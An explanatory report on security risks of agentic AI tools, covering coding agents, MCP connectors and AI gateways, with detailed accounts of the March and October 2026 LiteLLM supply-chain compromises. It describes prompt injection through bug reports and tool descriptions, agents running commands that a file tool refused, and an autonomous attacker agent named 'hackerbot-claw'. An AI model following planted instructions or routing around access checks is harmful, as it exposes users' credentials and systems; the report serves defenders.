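# Security Risks of Agentic AI Tools: Shared Infrastructure and Targets for Attackers

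## What agentic AI tools are and why they concentrate risk

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. While a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent can open files, run commands, query a database or send an email, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Most agents so far do software work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that software development accounted for 67 per cent of them and 90 per cent of downloads.

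An agent depends on the framework it runs on, the service that carries its requests to a model, and the connectors that link it to mail, code or databases. All of these count as agentic AI tools. They attract attackers because they hold many passwords and keys, and because a great many organisations have installed the same tools.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent running on their laptop to fix a bug that a user reported and to open a pull request. The project's code is in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a repository.

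An agent begins by assembling text for the model: the request, standing instructions for the project, notes saved from earlier sessions (the agent's memory), and short descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. The model usually runs on a provider's servers and can only return text there, either an answer or a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used coding agent, calls this software the harness. Companies that build their own agents often take the harness from an agent framework, a software library or platform for building and running agents.

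This step already needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and grants access to it. Here, the credential is the developer's key or login for the model provider. In a company, the agent may have no provider key and instead send its text to an AI gateway, a service that holds the keys for many model providers and passes requests to them. LiteLLM is an open-source example. Whoever controls the gateway can read every prompt and answer that passes through it.

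Next the agent needs the bug report. It may fetch this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers agents a tool or data source. Each server provides a name and a plain-language description for each of its tools, and the model picks from the list. The GitHub server logs in with the developer's token, so the agent can read whatever that token can read, which may include private repositories unrelated to the bug. If the token allows writing, the agent can make changes too.

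The bug report was written by a stranger, since anyone with an account can file one on most public projects. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

The agent needs no further credential to search and edit the code, because it runs under the developer's own account on the laptop. Anthropic's agent works in the project's folder and needs permission for files elsewhere, but in the terminal it can run "any command you could run". A restriction on one tool may therefore do little to limit the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found access checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a file write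 that the file tool refused succeeded through the command line. Anthropic's agent saves a snapshot before each file edit, which makes edits easy to undo, but it cannot do the same for changes to a remote database.

The agent then runs the tests, which often requires first installing the project's packages from a package registry, a public collection such as PyPI or npm from which developers download software components. These packages contain other people's code, which runs with the developer's rights and can reach any keys in configuration files on the machine. The agent's own components may also be installed from a registry. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, describes a working agent as a tree of processes: the agent, the MCP servers that it starts through package runners, and the shells and browsers that those programs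 control.

Last, the agent commits the change and opens the pull request with the developer's GitHub credential, so GitHub may be unable to tell the agent from the developer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper proposing hardware-bound logins for agents, lists this lack of attribution among the main ways that agents' credentials fail. The pull request triggers the project's build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. The pipeline runs elsewhere with its own credentials, which in some projects allow it to publish new versions to a registry.

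Another agent may run in the pipeline. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of about 196,000 active GitHub repositories and found agents in the pipelines of 6,345, or roughly 3 per cent. Most of these agents reviewed pull requests or sorted incoming reports. The share was higher, at 7.9 per cent, among repositories less than a year old.

A setting determines how much of this the developer watches. In manual mode, the developer must approve each file edit and shell command before Anthropic's agent carries it out. Current versions default to an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

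An agent can do the same job with far less access. GitHub says only people with write access to a repository can set its hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, to work. The agent never receives comments from anyone else, and it can push to only one branch. A human must review and merge the result, and the person who requested the change cannot approve it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent can access only that repository and the secrets added to its environment. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give each user, program or agent only the access its task requires. A firewall also restricts the agent's internet traffic, but GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* notes that the default settings let it download dependencies. A poisoned package could still get in that way, unless the automatic check of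 new dependencies against known malware catches it.

A local agent can get part of the same protection from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach.

### Packages, pipelines and vulnerability records

A typical program contains code from dozens or hundreds of packages, most of which its developers never chose, because packages bring in other packages. Anyone who can publish under a trusted package's name can reach everyone who installs it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust. The exposure window is the time during which people can download the malicious release. Even a few minutes can matter, because build pipelines download packages automatically at all hours, with no one checking them.

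The standard precaution is to pin each dependency to an exact version, ideally checked by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A project with pinned dependencies will not automatically pick up a new malicious release. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already unsafe, and it delays security fixes until someone updates the pinned version.

Pipelines need the same care because they are built largely from reusable steps that other people publish. Few pipelines that run agents get that care. In agent workflows that bug reports or comments can trigger, Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 24 per cent of the ready-made agent steps were pinned by hash. Only 19 per cent of the workflows stated which permissions the pipeline's access token should have.

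Defenders share a system for recording software flaws, as distinct from malicious releases. A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability by year and serial number, so vendors, researchers and scanning programs can all refer to the same flaw. A CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly that would damage the affected system, but not how many other services a particular installation holds keys for. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have already used.

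These records can trail events by months. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) gives the dates for one flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which let outsiders bypass the gateway's login and reach some of the tools behind it. The developers fixed it in April 2026. Wiz, a Google-owned cloud security company, saw attackers using it on July 7, a day before the CVE entry appeared. CISA listed it on September 2, over four months after the fix, so a company that waited for the listing before updating had been exposed to attacks for at least eight weeks.

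Malicious releases fit this system badly. A CVE entry normally describes a mistake, whereas a poisoned package works as the attacker intended. A severity score also adds little when the only sensible response is to remove the package. GitHub's hosted agent therefore checks every new dependency separately for malware advisories and for vulnerabilities with a high or critical score.

### Where the risk gathers

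These tools concentrate risk in three ways. Many organisations depend on the same component, a single installation holds keys to many services, and one program both reads untrusted text and takes privileged actions.

Dependence on shared components is strongest among connectors and gateways. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) reports MCP servers in at least 80 per cent of the cloud environments it observed, and Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third. Use of agent frameworks is more varied. At least 57 per cent of organisations had deployed some self-hosted agent technology, but no framework dominated. Even so, different frameworks can depend on the same library. Both OpenAI's agent kit and the popular framework LangChain, for example, include MCP as a dependency. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, reported more than 110 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software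 kits in spring 2026.

Wiz's figures come from hundreds of thousands of environments. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026), the company describes them as lower bounds, not as a measure of global adoption. They show that a component is present, but not that a business relies on it. Download counts include repeat downloads of the same package by automated builds.

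Keys pile up most visibly on developers' machines. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scanned laptops in a 2026 trial of a new product and found an average of 150 secrets on each, according to its *Extending our mission with developer endpoint protection*. Its chief executive told SecurityBrief UK that 40 per cent of the secrets were in the directories or logs of AI tools. Many would be of little use to a thief. One laptop at a European telecoms company held about 2,000 secrets, of which GitGuardian classed ten as critical, but seven of those ten still worked on production systems, and a thief could have taken all seven at once.

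Connectors add to the number of credentials in use because each one needs its own access. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 per cent required credentials. About 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, expiring permissions. Anyone who holds a fixed key can use it, and *Securing API keys on your workstation* points out that a thief with the key doesn't need the second login factor that a person signing in would have to supply.

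Gateways and agents for everyday use collect keys on a larger scale. LiteLLM, a gateway, can hold one for each of more than 100 model providers. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT user who asks for help preparing a meeting, which may involve a calendar, Slack messages, email and Google Drive. Users can connect personal agents such as OpenClaw to similar services. Security engineers call everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component its blast radius, and for these tools it extends well past the machine they run on. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises that after a break-in at a gateway, a security team should review every credential, MCP connection and downstream service the gateway could reach.

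The way people now use agents mixes untrusted text with privileged action. Stein sorted agent tools into those that read, those that reason and those that act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the action tools' share of use rose from 27 to 65 per cent, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, without data on whether anyone ran the tools afterwards, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. General-purpose tools make an agent more likely to encounter planted instructions, because they let it browse the open web, and they also give it the means it needs to carry those instructions out.

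*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found 881 agent workflows in build pipelines in which text from outsiders had a path to the agent and onward to some effect. An effective guard blocked the path in 362 of them (41.1 per cent), and it was usually built into the ready-made agent step rather than added by the project. Most of the effects (78.8 per cent) were modest write operations on GitHub, such as labelling, commenting on or editing issues.

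Ogenrwot and colleagues give a more favourable figure, finding that 85 per cent of workflows started by reports or comments restrict who may trigger them. They counted the restrictions declared in workflow files, whereas the other study counted the guards that would actually stop an attack on a known path. Even by their measure, the share fell to 55 per cent for the 327 workflows using a trigger that can expose a project's secrets to outside contributors.

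The three concentrations can occur separately, and each needs its own remedy. A gateway can hold a hundred keys without ever processing bug reports. Pinning versions slows the spread of a bad release through a shared component, but it doesn't reduce the number of old tokens stored on a laptop. When the concentrations occur together, their effects multiply. A poisoned release of a popular gateway reaches many organisations and may reach many services within each one.

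### The objection that nothing here is new

Nearly all of these problems are familiar to security engineers. Services without passwords, keys stored in the wrong place and tampered libraries are old problems, and they have always been more common in popular new software. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, lists the usual failures of AI infrastructure and concludes that "none of these is exotic", but finds that the amount of unmonitored software with these failures is new. Wiz likewise says that the existing techniques of credential theft, misconfiguration and supply-chain compromise remain effective against AI components.

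There is good evidence that these risks are familiar ones. In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet and found 294 that accepted the default master key, a type of failure well known from home routers. Pipelines also had excessive privileges before agents were added to them. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 447,000 workflows in which 99.8 per cent ran with more privileges than they needed. Against that baseline, the low share of agent workflows that declare their permissions looks normal. On this view, the remedies are familiar too, but people have not applied them.

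Unlike ordinary software, agents have broad authority that a person has delegated to them, and they readily take instructions in natural language.

People give agents this authority on purpose. *Securing API keys on your workstation* says agents "generally require broad access to be useful". Restricting an agent's access makes it safer but limits what it can do. Li and colleagues tried to measure which checks on this authority are missing. They took 116 mechanisms from textbooks on operating systems, which keep programs on one computer from interfering with each other, and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. Eleven had carried over intact and 65 were missing. Most of the missing ones were protections. By default, an agent runs whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether that output follows the user's request or a sentence in a downloaded file. The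 count depends on what the researchers chose to compare agents against, and their experiments tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed.

The model treats even a tool's description as trusted instructions, so whoever writes the description can steer the agent without touching its code. Yang and colleagues say this attack has no analogue in traditional software. How much harm follows depends on the agent's authority. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same planted text that yields a misleading answer from a chatbot can lead an agent to run code or send data out.

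Programs have mistaken data for commands before. In SQL injection, a common web attack since the late 1990s, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Sending the command and the data separately reliably prevents this, but language models have no equivalent so far. That difference seems to be the strongest reason to treat agents as a new risk, though it doesn't show that they change everything. Defences against prompt injection try to add the separation. Until one does so reliably, careful operators have to assume that an agent will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, and limit what it could then do.

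The four classes of credential failure in *Agent Authenticator* include examples for both sides of the dispute. Two would be security problems even without AI: keys that any program on the machine can read, and keys that allow too much for too long. Missing attribution is harder to classify, since scripts have long acted under their owners' names, though they rarely chose their own steps. The remaining class is much more clearly specific to agents. Safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to constrain, so text that subverts the agent can also subvert the safeguard.

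The two positions imply different things about any given incident. If the failure was ordinary, a changed password, a revoked key or a pinned version would have stopped it, and the same attack would have worked against any popular library. If the agent made the difference, planted text or the agent's own authority must have done something that a stolen key or a poisoned package could not have done alone. An incident can also combine the two, when the attacker gets in by ordinary means but the damage spreads unusually far.

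## LiteLLM, March 2026: a poisoned security scanner reaches an AI gateway

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM on PyPI. They had obtained its publishing credential by poisoning Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. The attack did not involve prompt injection. Nearly every step depended on a credential that still worked when it shouldn't have, or on software that a pipeline installed without checking its version.

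### What LiteLLM does and what it holds

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from different providers, so developers can switch between them without rewriting much code. Developers can use it as a Python library in their own software, and companies can run it on a server as a gateway for all their applications. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports around 97 million downloads a month from PyPI. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* lists Stripe, Netflix and Google's agent development kit among its users. Other organisations have LiteLLM only because another package depends on it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands among the packages that can install it this way.

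A thief who steals a gateway's provider keys can run models at the victim's expense. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* describes the appeal: "you don't just get one key - you get the keyring". The machines that run or build a gateway usually also hold cloud and database credentials, which the March 24 malware collected too.

### From the scanner to the gateway

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it automatically in their pipelines, on machines that may also hold passwords and keys. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first breach to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline on GitHub and took a privileged access token. SOCRadar traces the weakness to a GitHub trigger that can let a stranger's pull request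 start a job with access to the project's secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises projects to avoid this trigger because it is hard to use securely.

SOCRadar attributes the February theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and says that TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the later stages, used the access that remained. But Aqua, in its timeline, treats the February and March intruders as the same.

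On March 1 the Trivy team disclosed the breach and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the replacement took a few days, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have copied the new secrets. Revoking every old credential before issuing any new one would have prevented this, though it would probably have halted Trivy's automation for a while.

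The attackers returned on March 19. Pipelines commonly refer to a ready-made step by its version tag, a label the publisher can later move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's scanning step, and all seven on its setup step, to malicious code. They copied the names and dates from the original changes so the history would look normal. They also published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. Datadog Security Labs found that Trivy's standard release process then distributed this version through channels including container registries and Linux packages.

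Users were unlikely to notice because the malicious code ran before the real scan, which then produced its normal output. Whoever controls a tag can point it to different code, but pipelines that identified the scanning step by its cryptographic hash would have kept running the old code. Aqua found the attack within about three hours, but the altered scanning step remained available until 05:40 UTC the next morning. On March 22 the attackers got in again and published two more malicious versions of Trivy. Aqua says its commercial products were unaffected because it builds them in a separate environment with separate credentials.

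LiteLLM's pipeline was among those that ran the poisoned scanner, Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, are frank about the company's mistakes and give three causes. The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, and all of the pipeline's steps ran in one shared environment. That environment also contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries, so Trivy could read them even though it was there only to scan.

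Fixing any one of the three would probably have stopped the attack. With a pinned version, the pipeline would have kept using a clean scanner. If scanning and publishing had run in separate environments, the scanner could not have stolen the publishing credential. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature can replace long-lived tokens with a short-lived token issued to an approved pipeline for each release. A stolen short-lived token soon expires, although malware running in the publishing step could use it immediately.

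The first malicious LiteLLM release, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Accounts differ on how they got there. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote that LiteLLM's build had produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload to PyPI that bypassed the official pipeline. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK answered that the accounts covered different stages of one attack. That answer explains how a theft in the pipeline could lead to an upload from elsewhere, but it doesn't support CloudSEK's claim that the build published the releases.

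The evidence favours a direct upload. The official Python advisory, reproduced in Openwall (2026), describes a token exposed through Trivy and then two uploads, and LiteLLM's developers found no malicious code in their main repository. The uploads used a valid token, so PyPI accepted them, and users accepted the releases because they were on PyPI under the right name. Releases made through Trusted Publishers can carry a signed record of their origin, which lets users detect a release made outside the project's usual process. LiteLLM had not yet adopted this.

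The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. A company checking whether it was affected therefore had to look for the package on all its machines, including those of teams that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. The Hacker News reports that researchers at Unit 42, a security research group, also found it reading the settings that commonly hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

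### Discovery and response

A mistake in the malware's code led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon found that his machine had run out of memory shortly after Python started. The malware launched a second Python process to do its work, but each new process triggered the malware again, so the processes multiplied until the machine stopped responding. McMahon traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM package and published his findings on FutureSearch's website. If the attackers had tested their code more carefully, it might have run unnoticed for much longer.

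Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers used a network of automated accounts to flood the GitHub discussion of the problem with spam, and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it. By then the news was spreading elsewhere. PyPI received 13 user reports through its malware-reporting button and quarantined LiteLLM, which blocked further downloads.

LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials and maintainer accounts, and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to examine the pipeline. They checked earlier releases against the source code and found them clean. They paused new releases until the end of March, when they published 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. Their planned changes included short-lived publishing credentials and a waiting period before the pipeline uses new versions of third-party packages.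 LiteLLM nevertheless published malware again in October 2026, after an attacker used one of its keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company had exposed the key in May and never revoked it.

The March attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program and the software it needs. LiteLLM built the image from pinned dependencies, so it did not include the compromised PyPI releases. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who installed from the source code on GitHub were also safe. Customers who built their own images that day with an unpinned copy of LiteLLM were not protected.

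The developers had pinned the dependencies of the product they shipped, but not the scanner in the pipeline that released it. Pinning only partly explains why the official image stayed clean. The credentials for publishing container images were in the same environment as the PyPI token, so an attacker could have used them to replace the image. LiteLLM's audit found no sign of tampering in the images it checked.

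### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes, and many reports repeat the figure. PyPI itself gives an exposure window of two hours and 32 minutes. Integrity360's timeline shows almost three hours. Legit Security counts about five and a half hours, up to when the packages were removed from PyPI, some time after the quarantine had blocked downloads.

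The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. It would put the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before McMahon's discovery and well before PyPI received its first report, 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, but the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined is about 1,700. PyPI's figure for the time to quarantine is therefore the better one. LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which is more cautious than its estimate.

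PyPI used the downloads to estimate how many users had pinned their version. At the normal rate, people and pipelines would have installed LiteLLM about 260,000 times during the window. Since 119,000 installations fetched a malicious release, roughly 40 to 50 per cent must have been taking the newest version. The estimate assumes normal traffic that day and counts installations rather than users.

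### The 2,500 organisations

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations under the heading of the LiteLLM attack, and put the number of potentially exposed build pipelines at 434,000. The list includes Cisco, Siemens, FedEx and Deloitte. CloudSEK compiled it from files that it believed the attackers had captured. It obtained the files from confidential sources and traced each one to the organisation it came from. It did not survey the organisations or examine their systems.

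A captured file often contains the settings of the machine that ran a pipeline job. CloudSEK searched these settings for the machine's name and the email domains of people who had changed the code, to identify the organisation each file came from. It rated a match as high confidence only if the organisation's domain appeared. It gave a medium rating if it had only the name of a code repository, since anyone can copy another company's project. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it then worked out the owner a second time from the logs, and withheld the match if the two results differed.

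The number of pipelines is much less certain. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that 434,000 is a count of captured files and transfers of stolen data, and that it had not established how many separate pipelines or jobs they represent. A pipeline that runs every hour can produce many files. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, a separate analysis of what appears to be the same stolen data, counted 433,909 files and could tie 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains, leaving almost three quarters without a named owner. Some of those unattributed files contain working passwords and keys, so some victims probably appear on neither company's list.

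Hudson Rock also gives an example of how a match can go wrong. The email address in one file pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the breach was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. An alert based on the email address would have gone to the wrong security team.

A larger problem is that most of the exposure did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisation records, each of which lists when the attackers' files were first and last seen. The earliest of these times is 22 minutes after the attackers altered Trivy's tags on March 19. The attackers were already collecting data from 2,085 of the organisations, or 95 per cent, before the malicious LiteLLM releases existed, most likely because those organisations had run Trivy. Arghire (2026), who had reported in SecurityWeek that the 2,500 were LiteLLM's victims, followed two days later with an article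 headed "Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise".

Only about 100 organisations first appear in the dataset on March 24. LiteLLM may have had more victims, because some of the other organisations may have been hit twice and many files have no known owner. Still, the small number makes the dataset poor evidence for what an attack on an AI gateway can do, because the dataset's scale reflects how many pipelines ran a popular security scanner.

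CloudSEK describes its figures as potential exposure and warns against reading them as proof that attackers compromised every organisation listed. The files are supposedly stolen, but a file from a company's pipeline may contain nothing useful. Volkswagen's entry, for example, shows 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. SOCRadar found another organisation with 3,459 secrets that came from six files, and suggests that totals like this can reflect one very long dump of settings rather than deep access. A stolen key may have expired or had few permissions, and even a powerful one does harm only if somebody uses it. CloudSEK, which sells a service for monitoring AI systems, would not tell The Hacker News whether any organisation had disputed its inclusion.

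Confirmed cases of harm are far fewer, and most lead back to Trivy. The Hacker News lists three:

| Organisation | Route | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, an AI recruiting company | LiteLLM | It found unauthorised activity and contained it |
| Checkmarx, a software security company | Trivy | Attackers entered its GitHub repositories and published malicious software |
| European Commission | Trivy | Attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data from a cloud account |

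The EU's own cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, made the assessment in the Commission's case with high confidence. Arghire reports that a criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB of data from Mercor, a much larger loss than the company's statement describes.

### TeamPCP and the arrests

The malware in the altered Trivy releases contained the name TeamPCP. Aqua noted that someone else could have put it there to mislead investigators, but considered the attribution plausible because of the overlap with the group's earlier tools and methods. Google also links the campaign to TeamPCP, and SOCRadar reports that the group publicly claimed responsibility for the LiteLLM compromise.

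TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for hiding malicious code in open-source software and extorting its victims. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how the group worked in a cycle. TeamPCP poisoned a tool that programmers use, stole credentials from those who installed it, and used the credentials to poison the tools those programmers maintained. The LiteLLM attack was one round of this cycle. In May the group offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest supply-chain attack with its published code, and it scored entries by how often people downloaded the compromised packages. Such a rule encourages attackers to target the kind of shared component that agents depend on.

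Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, in late August 2026 after an investigation with the FBI. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face a combined 14 offences and that police allege both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency. The FBI describes the younger man as TeamPCP's alleged leader, according to SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers*. Police called the group a highly organised syndicate, but Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described it to Krebs as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" drawn from several gangs. If Larsen is right, the two arrests may do less to stop the attacks than they would in a group with a fixed hierarchy.

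Police estimate that the whole campaign may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, but they give no separate figure for LiteLLM. Other criminals could already buy the stolen data by the time of the arrests. SOCRadar had seen a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of it, and the FBI had warned in July that people associated with the group were likely to use the credentials long after the original thefts. TechRadar reports that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested several leaked keys and found that they still worked in August, although the organisation they belonged to insisted that it had replaced them.

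## LiteLLM, October 2026: one unrevoked key leads to a malicious release

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's official release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of the gateway, 1.107.0. An attacker had got into the company's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its repositories, with a key that LiteLLM accidentally made public in May, and had taken control of it. Staff noticed the mistake at the time and knew the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. Because the malicious release came from the official pipeline, it was much harder to tell from a real one than the March releases, which attackers had uploaded outside the pipeline with a stolen publishing token.

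### From a leaked file to the owner's account

LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was wrong. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the company initially believed that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal gateway open to the internet. This was plausible because LiteLLM had dealt in March with a fault that could write keys into the gateway's logs in plain text. Two days after the malicious release, Wang (2026) corrected the explanation in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, a full account written with the company's director of security, Oliver Jensen.

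LiteLLM Agent Platform was an experimental tool that ran coding agents on a server and let them open pull requests on GitHub. On May 27, LiteLLM exposed the master key to its own installation of the platform by committing a configuration file to a public repository. Staff quickly noticed and overwrote the commit, removing the file from the repository's visible history. They also noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but the master key stayed valid.

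Removing the file did little good once it had been public. Anyone could have copied it, and GitHub often keeps an overwritten commit available to people who know its address. Wang's account links to the old version. Revoking the key would have made every copy useless, but the key kept working for four and a half months.

On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the token the platform used to log in to GitHub. This token came from GitHub's command-line program and belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker had the owner's access to every repository. Two-factor login did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues these tokens after a person has passed the second check. Wang notes that the tokens also bypass the extra login prompts that GitHub shows before sensitive changes.

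The attacker went after more identities at 22:11 UTC that evening, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker added commits to temporary branches in two of the company's repositories, which started pipeline jobs that sent out the tokens and secrets those pipelines could read. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the records of both jobs within minutes, but Zanki still found evidence of them (*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, 2026).

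An attacker who already has the owner's token gains little extra access from two engineers' tokens, but can use them to disguise the attack. One account can propose a change and another can approve it, which looks like ordinary teamwork in GitHub's records.

In March, a pipeline job had also been able to read credentials it didn't need. LiteLLM had since rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments, but jobs in other repositories could still access engineers' personal tokens. The attacker also took tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more.

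### Why a tool for pull requests could reach every repository

Agents on the platform could only propose changes, which is one of the safer ways to let an agent work on a project.

GitHub, however, checks only what a token permits, not its intended use, and this one permitted everything the organisation's owner could do. Wang says that the token did not belong to a service account (one set up for a program rather than a person) and that nobody had narrowed its permissions. An account with write access to only the few repositories the agents worked on would have worked equally well. By comparison, GitHub's own hosted agent can push to only one branch of one repository.

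If the token had been restricted, an outsider with the leaked key could still have misused the platform, but the damage would have been limited to those few repositories. A token that expired after an hour would have helped less, because the attacker could have collected a new one from the platform whenever necessary, though each visit would have given someone another chance to notice.

Because the platform stored the owner's token, its master key was as useful to an attacker as the owner's login. In May, someone ranking leaked keys by the importance of the systems they open would have put this one near the bottom, because it opened an experimental tool that could only make suggestions. They would have seen the risk only if they had known which credentials the tool held.

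The attack did not require a language model to misbehave. No agent followed planted instructions, and a build server holding the same token would have been just as dangerous. But the platform's purpose helps explain why the token was there. Agents that run on a server work while their developers are away, so someone has to leave a working credential where the agents can use it. For an experiment, the quickest credential to supply is a token that someone already has.

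### The safeguards on the release

After March, LiteLLM had moved its release process into a separate repository with stricter rules than its other repositories. The attacker planned to change that repository so that the pipeline would fetch source code from a malicious copy of LiteLLM with a nearly identical name.

The attacker first tried to do this quietly, by proposing the change and getting it approved. The attempt failed because the release repository restricted approvals so tightly that even the tokens of three people at the company were not enough to merge the change.

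However, an owner can switch such rules off. On the morning of October 21, the attacker used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Wang calls this the noisier approach because it leaves conspicuous entries in the organisation's audit log. The restrictions therefore stopped anyone with only an engineer's rights and forced the attacker to use a more visible method. But the log entries could protect the project only if someone acted on them in time. The attacker finished these changes at around four in the morning in California, where LiteLLM has its offices, about half an hour before the release. The company learned of the attack only after the malicious version was out.

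A second safeguard should have kept the altered pipeline from publishing a release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account must approve it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, so a remote attacker can't use it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any one engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

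LiteLLM had changed the rule to speed up releases and backports, which are fixes applied to older versions that customers still use. An announcement by LiteLLM (2026) shows how busy the release team was. On October 6 the company had finished a fix for a critical flaw that could give outsiders administrator rights over gateways with an enterprise licence. It distributed the fix privately until October 27 so that those customers had time to update before attackers could study it. For three weeks the team had to build, test and publish every release twice, while the number of backports had also risen sharply. The announcement doesn't connect this workload to the relaxed rule, but the workload would have given the team an understandable reason to want fewer trips to the office where the only device was kept.

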